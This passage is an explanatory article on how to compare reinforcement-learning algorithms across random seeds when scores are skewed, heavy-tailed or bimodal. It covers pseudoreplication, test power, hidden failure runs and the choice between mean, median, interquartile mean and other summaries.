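# Comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms across random seeds when scores are not normally distributed

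## Scores, seeds and the logic of a statistical test

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Training depends heavily on chance. A researcher who trains the same network twice on the same task, changing only the number that starts the random number generator (the seed), can get one network that performs well and another that performs very badly. "Algorithm A beats algorithm B" is therefore a claim about two probability distributions of scores, and researchers usually have only a few training runs from each. Many standard statistical tools work best on normally distributed (bell-shaped) data, but reinforcement-learning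 scores often don't fit that shape. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two popular algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, and a statistical test rejected normality for about two thirds of the resulting distributions.

### From return to score

A *policy* is the rule that a trained network embodies for turning observations into actions. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until the goal, a failure or a time limit. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards,

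G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹R_T,

where T is the number of steps and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For measuring performance, researchers often set γ to 1 and simply add the rewards up. An *evaluation episode* is one that the policy plays with learning switched off, purely so that somebody can measure it.

A *run* is one complete training of an algorithm from one random *seed*, the integer that initialises the random number generator. The *score* is the single number that summarises the run. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, use the usual score, which is the mean return over 100 evaluation episodes after training. Tanaka and Mahmood instead average the returns of all the episodes played during training, which rewards fast learning as well as good final performance.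 Some researchers use the best evaluation result from any point in training. On Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games with little training time, Agarwal and colleagues found that switching between final and maximum scores changed the results by more than the difference between algorithms.

In such a comparison, an "algorithm" means one implementation with its hyperparameters (learning rate, network size and so on) fixed in advance. The seed is not part of the algorithm. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) write in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, "The random seed is not an hyperparameter". A researcher who tries ten seeds and publishes only the best one is selecting a result for its luck.

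Runs of the same algorithm differ partly because the network starts from random weights and the agent picks some actions at random to explore. The environment may also be random, for instance in where an episode begins. These differences can compound because a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data. An agent that happens to reach the goal early then learns from successes that another has never had. Hardware also contributes, since a graphics processor (GPU) may add the same numbers in a different order each time and round them differently.

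How much of the randomness the seed controls depends on the set-up. *GzDRL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with the robot simulator Gazebo, reports making the simulator deterministic and training a hovering task five times from one seed. The five learning curves were identical. Five different seeds, with the environment's own seed and everything else held fixed, gave widely dispersed curves. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) repeated six runs on a laptop processor and got the same weights bit for bit. Agarwal and colleagues warn that fixing the seed may leave some of the randomness in place on GPUs. "Ten runs" is therefore a slightly safer phrase than "ten seeds", though most people use them interchangeably.

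### A thousand episodes, one observation

If one trained agent plays 1,000 evaluation episodes, the 1,000 scores are a sample of one for a claim about the algorithm, because all the episodes share the same weights and hence the same luck in training. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) likens the agent to an individual laboratory rat and the algorithm to its subspecies. Sending one rat through a maze a thousand times teaches a researcher a great deal about that rat but little about its subspecies. Treating such repeated measurements as independent samples is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives an example from computer networking, in which a million simulated packets from a single run are one experimental unit observed a million times.

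The arithmetic is short. Let σ_run be the standard deviation between runs of the policies' true average returns, and σ_ep the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. With n runs and m evaluation episodes per run, the variance of the overall mean is

σ_run²/n + σ_ep²/(n·m).

Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. If the standard deviation is σ_run = 50 between runs and σ_ep = 100 between episodes within a run, the mean of one run with 1,000 episodes has a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) of √(2,500 + 10), or about 50. Treating the episodes as independent observations of the algorithm would give 100/√1,000, or about 3.2, which understates the standard error by a factor of about sixteen. Spreading the same 1,000 episodes over ten runs reduces the true standard error to about 16. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design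 for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive the same two-level structure outside reinforcement learning, where a larger test set reduces the noise from test items but only more runs reduce the noise from seeds.

Reveron-Fonseca measured the two parts separately by training two agents, one with a recurrent memory and one without, on 30 seeds each in a small grid world, then evaluating every finished policy three more times. Evaluation noise made up 16% of the between-run variance in final success for the agent with memory and 37% for the agent without it. Detecting a true gap of five percentage points would take 43 seeds per agent if each policy were evaluated once on 64 maps, or 36 if it were evaluated three times.

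Unlike the other summaries in that experiment, the yes/no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task was mostly evaluation noise (76%), and replaying the saved policies changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. Extra evaluations halved the number of seeds this verdict needed to detect a ten-point gap, from 93 to 46. These figures come from one task and very small networks, so they will not transfer directly, but re-evaluating saved policies takes little compute and would provide the equivalent figures for another task. Even for this verdict, each run is still one observation, and the extra episodes only make that observation less noisy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to refining already trained models by reinforcement learning, gives a matching rule for planning, which is that only the spread between independent runs belongs in a formula for how many seeds to use.

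Training runs take a lot of computation, so researchers make few of them. Under the standard protocol, five runs on each of some fifty Atari games took more than 1,000 GPU-days. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues described three to ten runs as prevalent, and five or fewer as common ever since DQN, the network that learned to play Atari games. The latest systematic count appears to be in *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023), which covers the deep reinforcement-learning papers at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of the 18 with MuJoCo robot-simulation tasks, 11 used three to five runs and only three used more than ten.

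There seems to be no comparable census for 2025 or 2026, and the number of seeds varies between papers. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses ten seeds for its main results; three seeds left the order of the methods unresolved. *RL-IF* (2026) uses "at least 3". *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), which studies language models, uses one seed per configuration because of cost. Three papers cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that small samples are still in use.

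### What a test computes

With only a few runs, the worse algorithm can easily score higher. Colas and colleagues illustrate this with three draws from each of two overlapping normal distributions. A statistical test is a rule for deciding when a gap in scores is too large to attribute to chance.

The test starts from a *null hypothesis* of no difference, which might be that both algorithms have the same mean score or the stronger claim that they have the same score distribution. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold chosen beforehand, usually 5%.

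In an invented example, algorithm A scores 310, 340, 355 and 395 in four runs, and algorithm B scores 220, 250, 265 and 305. Their means are 350 and 260, a gap of 90. If both algorithms had the same score distribution, each of the 70 ways to choose which four of the eight scores to call "A" would be equally likely. Only the actual split and the same split with the labels swapped produce a gap of 90 or more in either direction, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. This is below the 5% threshold, so the researcher rejects the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same.

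How large is a gap of 90? The *relative effect size* answers in units of the scores' own spread:

relative effect size = |μ_A − μ_B| / √((σ_A² + σ_B²)/2),

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of an algorithm's scores, and the denominator is the pooled standard deviation. In the example both samples have a standard deviation of about 35, so the estimate is roughly 2.5. The measure lets one compare a gap in game points with a gap in metres walked, but it says nothing about whether either gap matters to anyone.

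A *confidence interval* gives a range of plausible values for the true difference. In the example, the usual formula for small samples from normal distributions gives a 95% interval from about 29 to 151, which is wide for a gap of 90. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times with fresh runs, 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the *coverage*, which can fall below 95% when the formula's assumptions fail. An interval for a mean also differs from a range within which individual runs fall. Tanaka and Mahmood point out that the interval for a mean keeps narrowing as runs are added, even if the runs stay just as spread out.

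A test can reject a null hypothesis that is true, which is a *false positive*, or miss a difference that exists. The *false positive rate* is the probability of rejection when the null hypothesis is true. The chosen threshold is the test's *nominal level*, the false positive rate it is meant to have, but the actual rate may be higher or lower. *Power* is the probability of detecting a difference that exists, and it grows with the number of runs and the relative effect size. For normal scores with equal spread, an ordinary t-test on five runs per algorithm has a power of only about 29% when the relative effect size is 1.

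Low power also makes positive findings less reliable. Suppose that 80 of 100 comparisons involve no real difference and 20 involve a relative effect size of 1. With a 5% false positive rate and 29% power, the 80 yield about four false positives and the 20 yield about six true ones. About 40% of the reported differences are false, even though every test worked as designed. With 80% power, the share would be 20%. The p-value is therefore a poor guide to the chance that a particular finding is wrong, which also depends on power and on how often new algorithms are really better.

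A failure to reject is even easier to misread. With only two or three runs, a result of "no significant difference" mostly reflects the number of runs. In a comparison that Knopov and Shvai re-examined, each method had two runs, and the methods would count as equivalent if they differed by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two runs per method had about a 3% chance of demonstrating equivalence. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance would take about twelve runs each.

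Partly because of such misreadings, Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests and recommend intervals and effect sizes instead. They object that a test gives an all-or-nothing result and that, with enough data, even a trivial difference becomes significant. The advice is sound for reporting, since an interval such as "29 to 151" gives a reader far more information than "p < 0.05". But intervals don't remove the statistical difficulty, because checking whether an interval for the difference excludes zero is itself a test. An interval with poor coverage will mislead just as often as a test with a high false positive rate.

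### What a non-parametric test still assumes

A *parametric* method assumes that the scores come from a family of distributions defined by a few numbers, nearly always the normal family with its mean and standard deviation. The familiar example is the t-test, which divides the difference between two means by an estimate of that difference's standard error. *Non-parametric* methods do not assume such a family. Rank tests use the order of the scores, permutation tests reshuffle the algorithm labels as in the example above, and the bootstrap resamples the observed runs with replacement.

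Non-parametric methods still make assumptions, despite a common belief that they make none. Colas and colleagues write that such tests "do not require assumptions on the type of distributions", which is fair but incomplete. They also say that the Mann-Whitney test, a rank test, assumes continuous distributions with the same shape and spread. Krishnamachari calls the bootstrap "not magic" and "not assumption-free".

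The standard versions of all these methods assume independent observations. A rank test on 1,000 episodes from each of two trained agents will probably give a tiny p-value, but the result applies only to those two agents and not to the algorithms that trained them.

Reshuffling the labels tests the null hypothesis that A and B have identical score distributions, not just equal means. If their means are equal but B's scores are more spread out, that hypothesis is false, and rejecting it need not mean that either algorithm is better on average. Similarly, the Mann-Whitney test compares medians only when the two distributions have a similar shape. The bootstrap treats the observed runs as representative of all possible runs, so if none of the ten failed, no resample will contain a failure.

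A parametric test can still be useful when its assumption is false. The t-test depends on the behaviour of means, and the mean of many runs tends towards a normal distribution even when single scores are not normally distributed, provided their variance is finite. Whether five or ten runs are enough depends on the shape of the score distribution, and this can be checked by simulation. The simulation repeatedly draws samples from two distributions that satisfy the null hypothesis, applies the test and counts the rejections. Colas and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each combination of test, distributions and sample size.

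## What the distribution of scores across seeds looks like

Such a simulation is only useful if its distributions resemble real ones, and five or ten runs are too few to tell what real ones look like. A few groups have trained one algorithm on one task a hundred times or more, mostly using small tasks where a run takes little compute. Many of the distributions they found are far from normal. Some are *skewed*, with one tail longer than the other. Some are *heavy-tailed*, with more extreme scores than a normal distribution of the same spread would produce. Others are *bimodal* or *multimodal*, with scores clustered around two or more separate values, called modes.

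### Hundreds of runs of one algorithm

Patterson and colleagues trained DQN 1,000 times on Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Most runs finished with a return near −450, and a smaller group finished near −250. The mean, about −425, doesn't show that some runs did much better than the rest. If every run had scored exactly −450 or −250, that mean would imply that one run in eight scored −250. A researcher with five runs would then have about an even chance of seeing no run with the higher score.

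*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) reports 250 runs of DQN on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. About 70% of the runs clustered around a return of 20, which is no better than acting at random, and about 30% clustered around 250, which is fairly good. The mean of such a mixture is roughly 90, so someone who saw only the mean would wrongly conclude that DQN usually learns a mediocre policy.

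The shape also depends on the settings. On Cartpole, smaller step sizes (the size of each update to the network) gave longer tails, and the top runs, the bottom runs and the average were each best at a different step size. On PuddleWorld, where the agent walks to a goal around puddles that reduce its reward, DQN's scores had two modes at every step size, near −600 and near −200. With a smaller step size, more runs scored near −200, but the mode itself did not shift. The mean can therefore improve only because fewer runs fail, even if the successful runs score no better.

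With different settings and a different measure of return, Patterson and colleagues found a more skewed distribution of scores for DQN on PuddleWorld. Nearly all runs did well, but about 5% scored very low.

Agarwal and colleagues plotted the scores from 100 runs of DER, a descendant of DQN built to learn from little data, on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k. Most of the distributions were skewed (as on Kung Fu Master), heavy-tailed (Bank Heist and Frostbite) or multimodal (Hero).

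Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compared continuous-control methods that let a learning agent consult an existing controller, with 100 seeds per method on three tasks and 50 on a fourth. Scores had heavy left tails on two of the tasks, a simulated aircraft flying a circle and a running cheetah, because some runs crash early. On the aircraft task, the scores of SAC, a standard algorithm used as the baseline without a controller, also had several modes. Because of these distributions, Berthelot et al. used a rank test instead of a t-test.

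### How runs end up in separate groups

Scores often fall into two groups because some runs find the reward and others never do. In the common version of MountainCar, the agent loses one point per step and the episode stops after 200 steps, so a policy that never reaches the flag scores exactly −200, however close it came. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite reinforcement-learning algorithms in *RLDiscover*, and tested its best version of DQN on this task with ten seeds. Eight runs scored between −154 and −121, and the other two scored exactly −200, as did all ten runs of ordinary DQN. The mean for the rewritten version was −144.9. An earlier evaluation of the same program used three seeds, two of which happened to fail, and its mean was −178.6.

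A three-seed mean varies widely here. The successful runs average about −131, so the mean of three runs is near −131, −154, −177 or −200 if none, one, two or all of them fail. With a failure rate of 20%, the probabilities of these outcomes are 51%, 38%, 10% and 1%. The draw that produced −178.6 was unlucky, but about one paper in ten would get a mean about that low.

The same study has a more extreme case, in which a rewritten program trained to pick up and place an object with a robot arm scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on its three seeds. The mean is about 965, which the results table lists as a 141-fold improvement over the baseline. Li and colleagues advise reading that row as a solution that "sometimes trains".

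An agent can also get stuck after finding some reward. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, trained an agent to solve equations one algebraic step at a time. In a set of eight runs with the same code and data, six learned the task and solved between 69% and 91% of the test equations. The other two stalled before crashing on a numerical error, and solved almost none. The mean over all eight was 63%, below every run that learned and far above the two that stalled. Across all variants of the training method that O'Keeffe tried, no run scored between 10% and 27%.

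The stalled runs in that experiment did learn, but at least 85% of the equations they solved during training came from the class that was easiest at that stage, whereas the successful runs solved equations from across the classes. On new equations, the stalled agents mostly repeated one action or alternated between two. O'Keeffe found no sign of inactive neurons or of a breakdown in the network's internal representation of equations. The most likely explanation is a feedback loop in which early success on easy equations led the agent to practise what already worked, so it never gathered the experience it needed for the harder ones.

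Some runs learn the task and then lose it. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports one group of eight runs with identical code in which five collapsed. The agents relied on a learned model of their environment, and the model's prediction error on held-out data kept improving during the collapses, so tracking that error would not have revealed them. On one type of graphics card, one seed's average return peaked at 99 and then fell to −32 by the end of training. On a newer card, the same seed peaked at 168 and ended at 158. A run that collapses can still look successful if its score is the best result from any point in training.

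A failed run can also score far worse than an agent that learns nothing. Patterson and colleagues saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew off into space and collected penalties until the episode was cut short. In Cliff World, some got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. Such runs give the score distribution a long left tail, and whether they should count towards an algorithm's score depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer.

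Limits on the score also distort the distribution. In the version of CartPole that Li and colleagues used, no run can score above 500. Their rewritten DQN scored 500, 500 and 353.6, so the reported standard deviation of 69 comes entirely from one run falling below the maximum. On MountainCar, the ten ordinary DQN runs have a standard deviation of zero because they all scored the minimum of −200, even though the agents may have behaved differently.

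The floor on scores in MountainCar depends on the episode cutoff, which is chosen by whoever sets up the task. Early versions had no cutoff, and agents often spent a few thousand steps on their first episode. Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm, EQRC, with cutoffs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Shorter cutoffs made the mean look better and reduced the variation between runs, because they limited how many points a stuck agent could lose. Two papers that use different cutoffs can therefore report quite different distributions for the same algorithm on nominally the same task.

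### Averaging episodes does not make runs normal

Scores can be non-normal across seeds even when each one is an average over many episodes. The central limit theorem applies only to the averaging within a run. More episodes reduce measurement noise but don't change the differences between runs, so the distribution of scores approaches the distribution of the policies' true average returns, whatever its shape. If that distribution has two peaks, more episodes make the peaks in the scores sharper.

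In MountainCar, the simplest case, each of the ten scores above is a mean over 30 episodes. A policy that always fails gets −200 in every episode, so evaluating it for 3,000 episodes would still give −200.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, separated evaluation noise from differences between runs on a much larger system, a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites through screenshots and clicks. They retrained the model to correct specific mistakes and measured how often the correction worked. Evaluation noise accounted for almost none of the variance. On the hardest correction in that analysis, ten runs still seemed to fall into two groups, and a single run had about a 30% chance of landing in the bad one. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. The rest came from which training data the run received, which changing only the seed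 would have missed, and from differences between repeated runs with the same data and seed.

A plot of episode scores can have two peaks even when all the runs are alike. *Let's Play Again* (2019) covers ten trained agents per algorithm and Atari game, each of which played 100 episodes. On Q\*bert, the scores of a single agent fell into two groups, and for one algorithm the mean, about 2,425, was among the rarest scores. If all ten agents have this same two-peaked pattern, their means will be close together and probably near normal. On Space Invaders, the two peaks appeared when the episodes of all the agents were pooled. If the peaks come from different agents, averaging each agent's scores will not remove them. Plotting one point per run distinguishes these two cases, which a histogram of all the episodes cannot do.

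### Scores that are close to normal

About a third of Tanaka and Mahmood's score distributions passed the normality test. Passing does not prove that a distribution is normal, but a sample of 100 runs would usually reveal a shape as extreme as DQN's on Cartpole.

On other tasks, the scores lie close together. Berthelot and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 10 on a scale of about 240 for a task in which the agent controls the water levels in four connected tanks. Li and colleagues got 3,575, 3,444 and 3,557 from three runs of a rewritten PPO, another standard algorithm, on a hopping robot. Scores with a narrow spread can still be non-normal, and three runs are too few to show the shape of a distribution. Still, any failures in the water-tank task would have to be very rare or very mild to leave the standard deviation so small.

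The mechanisms above suggest that scores will be roughly normal when the agent receives reward throughout, nothing can crash, and a slightly worse controller scores slightly worse, as in the water-tank task. A task with a single distant goal has none of these features. This is a guess from a few examples, and the running-cheetah task counts against it, because its scores had a heavy left tail even though its episodes always last their full length.

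### The chance of missing a failure mode

If a share p of all runs fail, the probability that n independent runs include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For DQN on PuddleWorld, where p is about 5%, the probability of seeing no failure is 0.95³ = 0.86 with three runs, 0.95⁵ = 0.77 with five and 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 with ten.

| Share of runs that fail | No failure in 3 runs | In 5 runs | In 10 runs | In 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
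|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 29 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 14 |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 3% | under 1% | 9 |

When a sample of runs includes no failures, its mean is too high and its spread is too small. Patterson and colleagues give an example with ten PuddleWorld runs that were all good. Several standard confidence intervals computed from those runs missed the true mean. They needed about 30 runs to estimate the mean accurately.

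A sample of ten runs that includes a failure can mislead too, because it puts the failure rate at 10% or more. A sample with no failures puts it at zero, so ten runs can never give an estimate of 5%. If someone compared DQN with itself on PuddleWorld, using ten runs for each copy, the chance that one copy would look reliable, with no failures, while the other had at least one is 2 × 0.60 × 0.40, or about 48%.

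The same formula gives an upper limit on the true failure rate when no run has failed. With ten runs, the limit at the usual 95% confidence level is 26%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. It is 45% with five runs and 63% with three.

### Looking at a handful of runs

With few runs, the best display is a plot with one dot per run. These are the ten MountainCar scores of the rewritten DQN:

```
  o                                     o o
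  o                      o     o   o  o o o
  +---------+---------+---------+---------+
-200      -180      -160      -140      -120
```

The two failures are clearly separated from the other runs. The usual summary of the same data, a mean and standard deviation of −144.9 ± 29.2, suggests a single cluster of scores around the mean. Two standard deviations below that mean is −203, a score that no run can get.

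Smooth density curves and violin plots need care with only ten scores, because they replace each score with a small bump and add the bumps together. With a common default bump width, about a tenth of the area under the curve for these scores would lie below −200. Each run's learning curve is also worth plotting, because it distinguishes a run that never learned from one that learned and then collapsed, even though the two may have the same final score.

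A formal test of normality is a poor substitute for looking at the scores. The Shapiro-Wilk test takes normality as its null hypothesis, and with five runs it has little power to reject it. Sahu and Pandey trained several corrections into their model, and one of them, clicking a particular filter button, had success rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76 over five seeds. Three runs mostly worked and two mostly did not, yet the test gives p ≈ 0.14. The first five MountainCar scores in the published list include one failure and give p ≈ 0.30, while all ten give p ≈ 0.004. Tests for bimodality also have little power with so few runs. The dip test, whose null hypothesis is a single peak, gave p = 0.07 for the ten runs that seemed to split into two groups.

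No test can detect a mode that is missing from the sample. If 5% of runs fail, 77% of five-run samples contain only successes, and these may well look normal. Passing a normality test at n = 5 is therefore almost no justification for using a method that assumes normality. Earlier runs of the same algorithm on the same task are a much better guide to the shape of the distribution, even if someone else ran them. For Atari 100k, Agarwal and colleagues released the scores of 100 runs per game for six algorithms.

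## Deciding which quantity to compare

If two algorithms have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the one with the higher mean also has the higher median and the better worst runs, and a single run of it beats a single run of the other more than half the time. With skewed or bimodal scores these can disagree, and "A is better than B" then has several meanings. Take an invented example in which two algorithms each train from ten seeds on one task, with scores from 0 to 100:

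A: 60, 62, 63, 65, 66, 67, 68, 70, 71, 73

B: 5, 8, 11, 78, 80, 81, 83, 85, 86, 88

Every run of A learned the task fairly well. Seven runs of B beat every run of A, and the other three failed.

| Quantity | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66.5 | 60.5 | A |
| Median | 66.5 | 80.5 | B |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | 66.5 | 69.7 | B |
| Probability of improvement over the other | 0.30 | 0.70 | B |
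| Share of successful runs (score of 50 or more) | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | A |
| Mean of the two worst runs | 61 | 6.5 | A |

The *median* is the middle score, or the average of the middle two when the number of runs is even. The *interquartile mean* (IQM) of n scores is the average of those left after dropping the lowest n/4 and the highest n/4, with n/4 rounded down. With ten runs, two scores are dropped from each end, so B's IQM is (11 + 78 + 80 + 81 + 83 + 85)/6 = 69.7, which still includes one failed run.

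The *probability of improvement* of B over A is the chance that a random run of B scores higher than a random run of A, with ties counted as half:

P(B > A) + ½ P(B = A).

The estimate comes from pairing every run of B with every run of A. B wins 70 of the 100 pairs, which gives 0.70. (The Mann-Whitney test uses the same count.)

The last row is a *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst fraction α of outcomes, here with α = 20%. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) proposed applying it to the final performance of all the training runs to measure how bad the worst runs are.

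### Which quantity suits whom

The mean is the right quantity for someone who will train once and values every point equally. Choosing B over A gives a 70% chance of gaining about 16.5 points and a 30% chance of losing about 58.5, which is an average loss of 6. The mean is also right for an organisation that trains on many similar problems and adds up the results. But it describes individual runs poorly. B's mean of 60.5 is more than 17 points from any score B produced. For this reason, Patterson and colleagues suggest plotting the learning curve of the median agent.

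If only winning counts, as in a contest between two trained agents, the probability of improvement is the better measure. It does not reflect the size of a win or a loss. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish an algorithm that is 1% better on every task from one that is 100% better. Similarly, if B's three failed runs had all scored 59, the probability of improvement would still be 0.70 and the median would still be 80.5, but B's mean would be 75.8 and hardly anyone would prefer A.

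*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) proposes this probability as the main criterion for comparing machine-learning methods. A researcher declares one method better only if the probability reaches a threshold γ. If γ were 0.75, B's 0.70 would be too low to declare B better.

Someone who can train several times and keep the best policy should compare the expected best of k runs. If the ten sorted scores x₁ to x₁₀ stand in for the whole score distribution, it is

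Σ xᵢ [(i/10)ᵏ − ((i−1)/10)ᵏ].

For k = 2 this gives 68.8 for A and 77.3 for B, and for k = 3 it gives 69.9 and 82.8. B overtakes A with a second run because there is only a 9% chance that both of B's runs fail. The extra runs require more training, and Chan and colleagues note that high variability between runs "requires a large search in order to find a model with good performance". Keeping the best run is legitimate when the aim is to use the policy, but it only works if the user can measure which run is best.

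That condition does not hold if the agent learns on a real machine, where a bad run does damage during training, or if the user has no trustworthy measure of success. In either case, the user should compare the worst runs and the share of runs that succeed, and A is far better on both. Chan and colleagues compared five continuous-control algorithms and, separately, four algorithms from the DQN family on 60 Atari games. They found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

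"Worst case" can also refer to episodes instead of training runs. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to repeated episodes of each trained policy, because a network's defender worries about the worst attack that a deployed agent will face. A policy can perform reliably across episodes even if the algorithm that trained it fails in three runs out of ten.

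### When the choice matters

A *performance profile* shows the extent of these disagreements by giving the share of runs that score above each threshold τ. At a threshold of 50, the share is 100% for A and 70% for B. At 75, it is zero for A and still 70% for B, so the two curves cross.

If one algorithm's profile is never below the other's and is somewhere above it, that algorithm *stochastically dominates* the other. Its mean is then higher, its median, IQM, success rate and worst runs are at least as good, and its probability of improvement is at least one half. The choice of quantity can therefore reverse which algorithm ranks higher only if the true profiles cross. Profiles from ten runs are rough, so a crossing in the sample may be due to chance, but plotting them requires no extra runs. *Let's Play Again* argued early on for reporting the whole distribution instead of a single number,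 and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches the profile alongside the IQM and the probability of improvement.

### The dispute over the interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) as a compromise between the mean and the median. A few extreme scores can dominate the mean. The median resists them but depends on the size of only one or two scores, which makes it noisy. The IQM averages the middle half of the scores, so it resists outliers and gives much narrower confidence intervals than the median. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) repeats the argument, emphasizing that unusually high scores inflate the mean and so overstate what an agent typically achieves.

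The evidence for the narrow intervals comes from scores pooled over many games. Researchers also use the IQM on single tasks, as *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for its learning curves. Patterson and colleagues object to this practice. In their experiments, the lowest-scoring runs were DQN's catastrophic failures, and dropping them means "simply ignoring" the algorithm's shortcomings. They think the IQM is most useful across sets of tasks, where it keeps trivial and impossible games from dominating the result, and they report that its proposers intended it for this use.

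They also compare the practice with animal research, where laboratories commonly exclude animals that perform badly. Biologists have a reason to do this because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks, but nobody has a comparable reason for excluding a failed run of DQN.

Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, defend the trimming in a case where it changed a ranking. They compared seven exploration methods on a range of tasks. One variant of their own method collapsed on some seeds in the two hardest mazes, and in one of these its standard deviation exceeded its mean. It came second by IQM but fifth by median on one of their two measures. They consider this an appropriate use of the IQM, because it describes typical performance without letting either tail drive the result. The median probably reflected the collapses because researchers usually average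 the seeds of each task before taking the median over tasks. On a single task, the median would not have reflected them either. Another variant of their method came first by every measure.

On a single task, whether the IQM is more stable than the mean depends on how often runs fail. Suppose B's successful runs all score about 83 and its failed runs about 8. In a ten-run experiment, each failure lowers the mean by 7.5 points. The first two failures leave the IQM unchanged, because the IQM drops the two lowest scores, but each of the next six lowers it by 12.5. With a true failure rate of 30%, the mean would be the most stable, with a standard deviation of about 11 points across repeated experiments, compared with 15 for the IQM and 19 for the median. With a failure rate of 5%, the IQM's standard deviation is only about 1.5 points, compared with 5 for the mean, because ten runs rarely include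 more than two failures.

The IQM of a small sample depends on how it is defined, since a quarter of ten runs is two and a half. Rounding down, and so dropping two runs from each end, gives B an IQM of 69.7. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written processor code, instead gives the scores at the boundary a fractional weight. B's third failure then counts half, and its IQM is 74.0. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) averages the scores between the first and third quartiles. With quartiles interpolated in the usual way, that excludes all three failures and gives 80.5. With only three runs, rounding down drops nothing, so the IQM is the mean.

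The rounded and fractional versions often give nearly the same result. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports both for six comparisons with 18 seeds, and they agree to within about 0.002 on differences of 0.07 to 0.5. The two versions differ a lot when the boundary falls in the gap between two groups of scores, as it does for B.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used the IQM on single tasks in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method, PBRR, uses preferences between pairs of behaviours to correct a badly specified reward function. They first compared it with other methods on three seeds, then added six more and reported the IQM of all nine, dropping the two best and two worst runs and averaging the middle five. They chose the IQM because the returns were "heavy-tailed or bimodal" in several settings. PBRR significantly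 beat every baseline at some stage of training in three of the four environments.

With nine seeds, a method that fails 20% of the time has at most two failures about 74% of the time, and its IQM then looks the same as if it never failed. Hidden failures matter more than usual here because one of the tasks is dosing insulin for a simulated diabetic patient, and PBRR is meant for cases where nobody can observe the true objective directly, so a user cannot train five policies and discard the bad ones. Dropping the worst runs did not necessarily favor PBRR, though. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the competing methods as less stable in three of the environments, so the trimming may have hidden part of PBRR's advantage.

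For a single task, Patterson and colleagues have the stronger argument. The IQM is a reasonable summary of how a run scores when nothing unusual happens, but a reader also needs to know how often something unusual happens. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting performance profiles and the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, alongside the IQM. With a target of 60, the gap is zero for A and 15.6 for B, and the three failures account for all of B's gap.

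### Reporting failures and spread

The share of successful runs is the simplest report on failures, and a *Wilson interval* gives its uncertainty. For an observed share p in n runs, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

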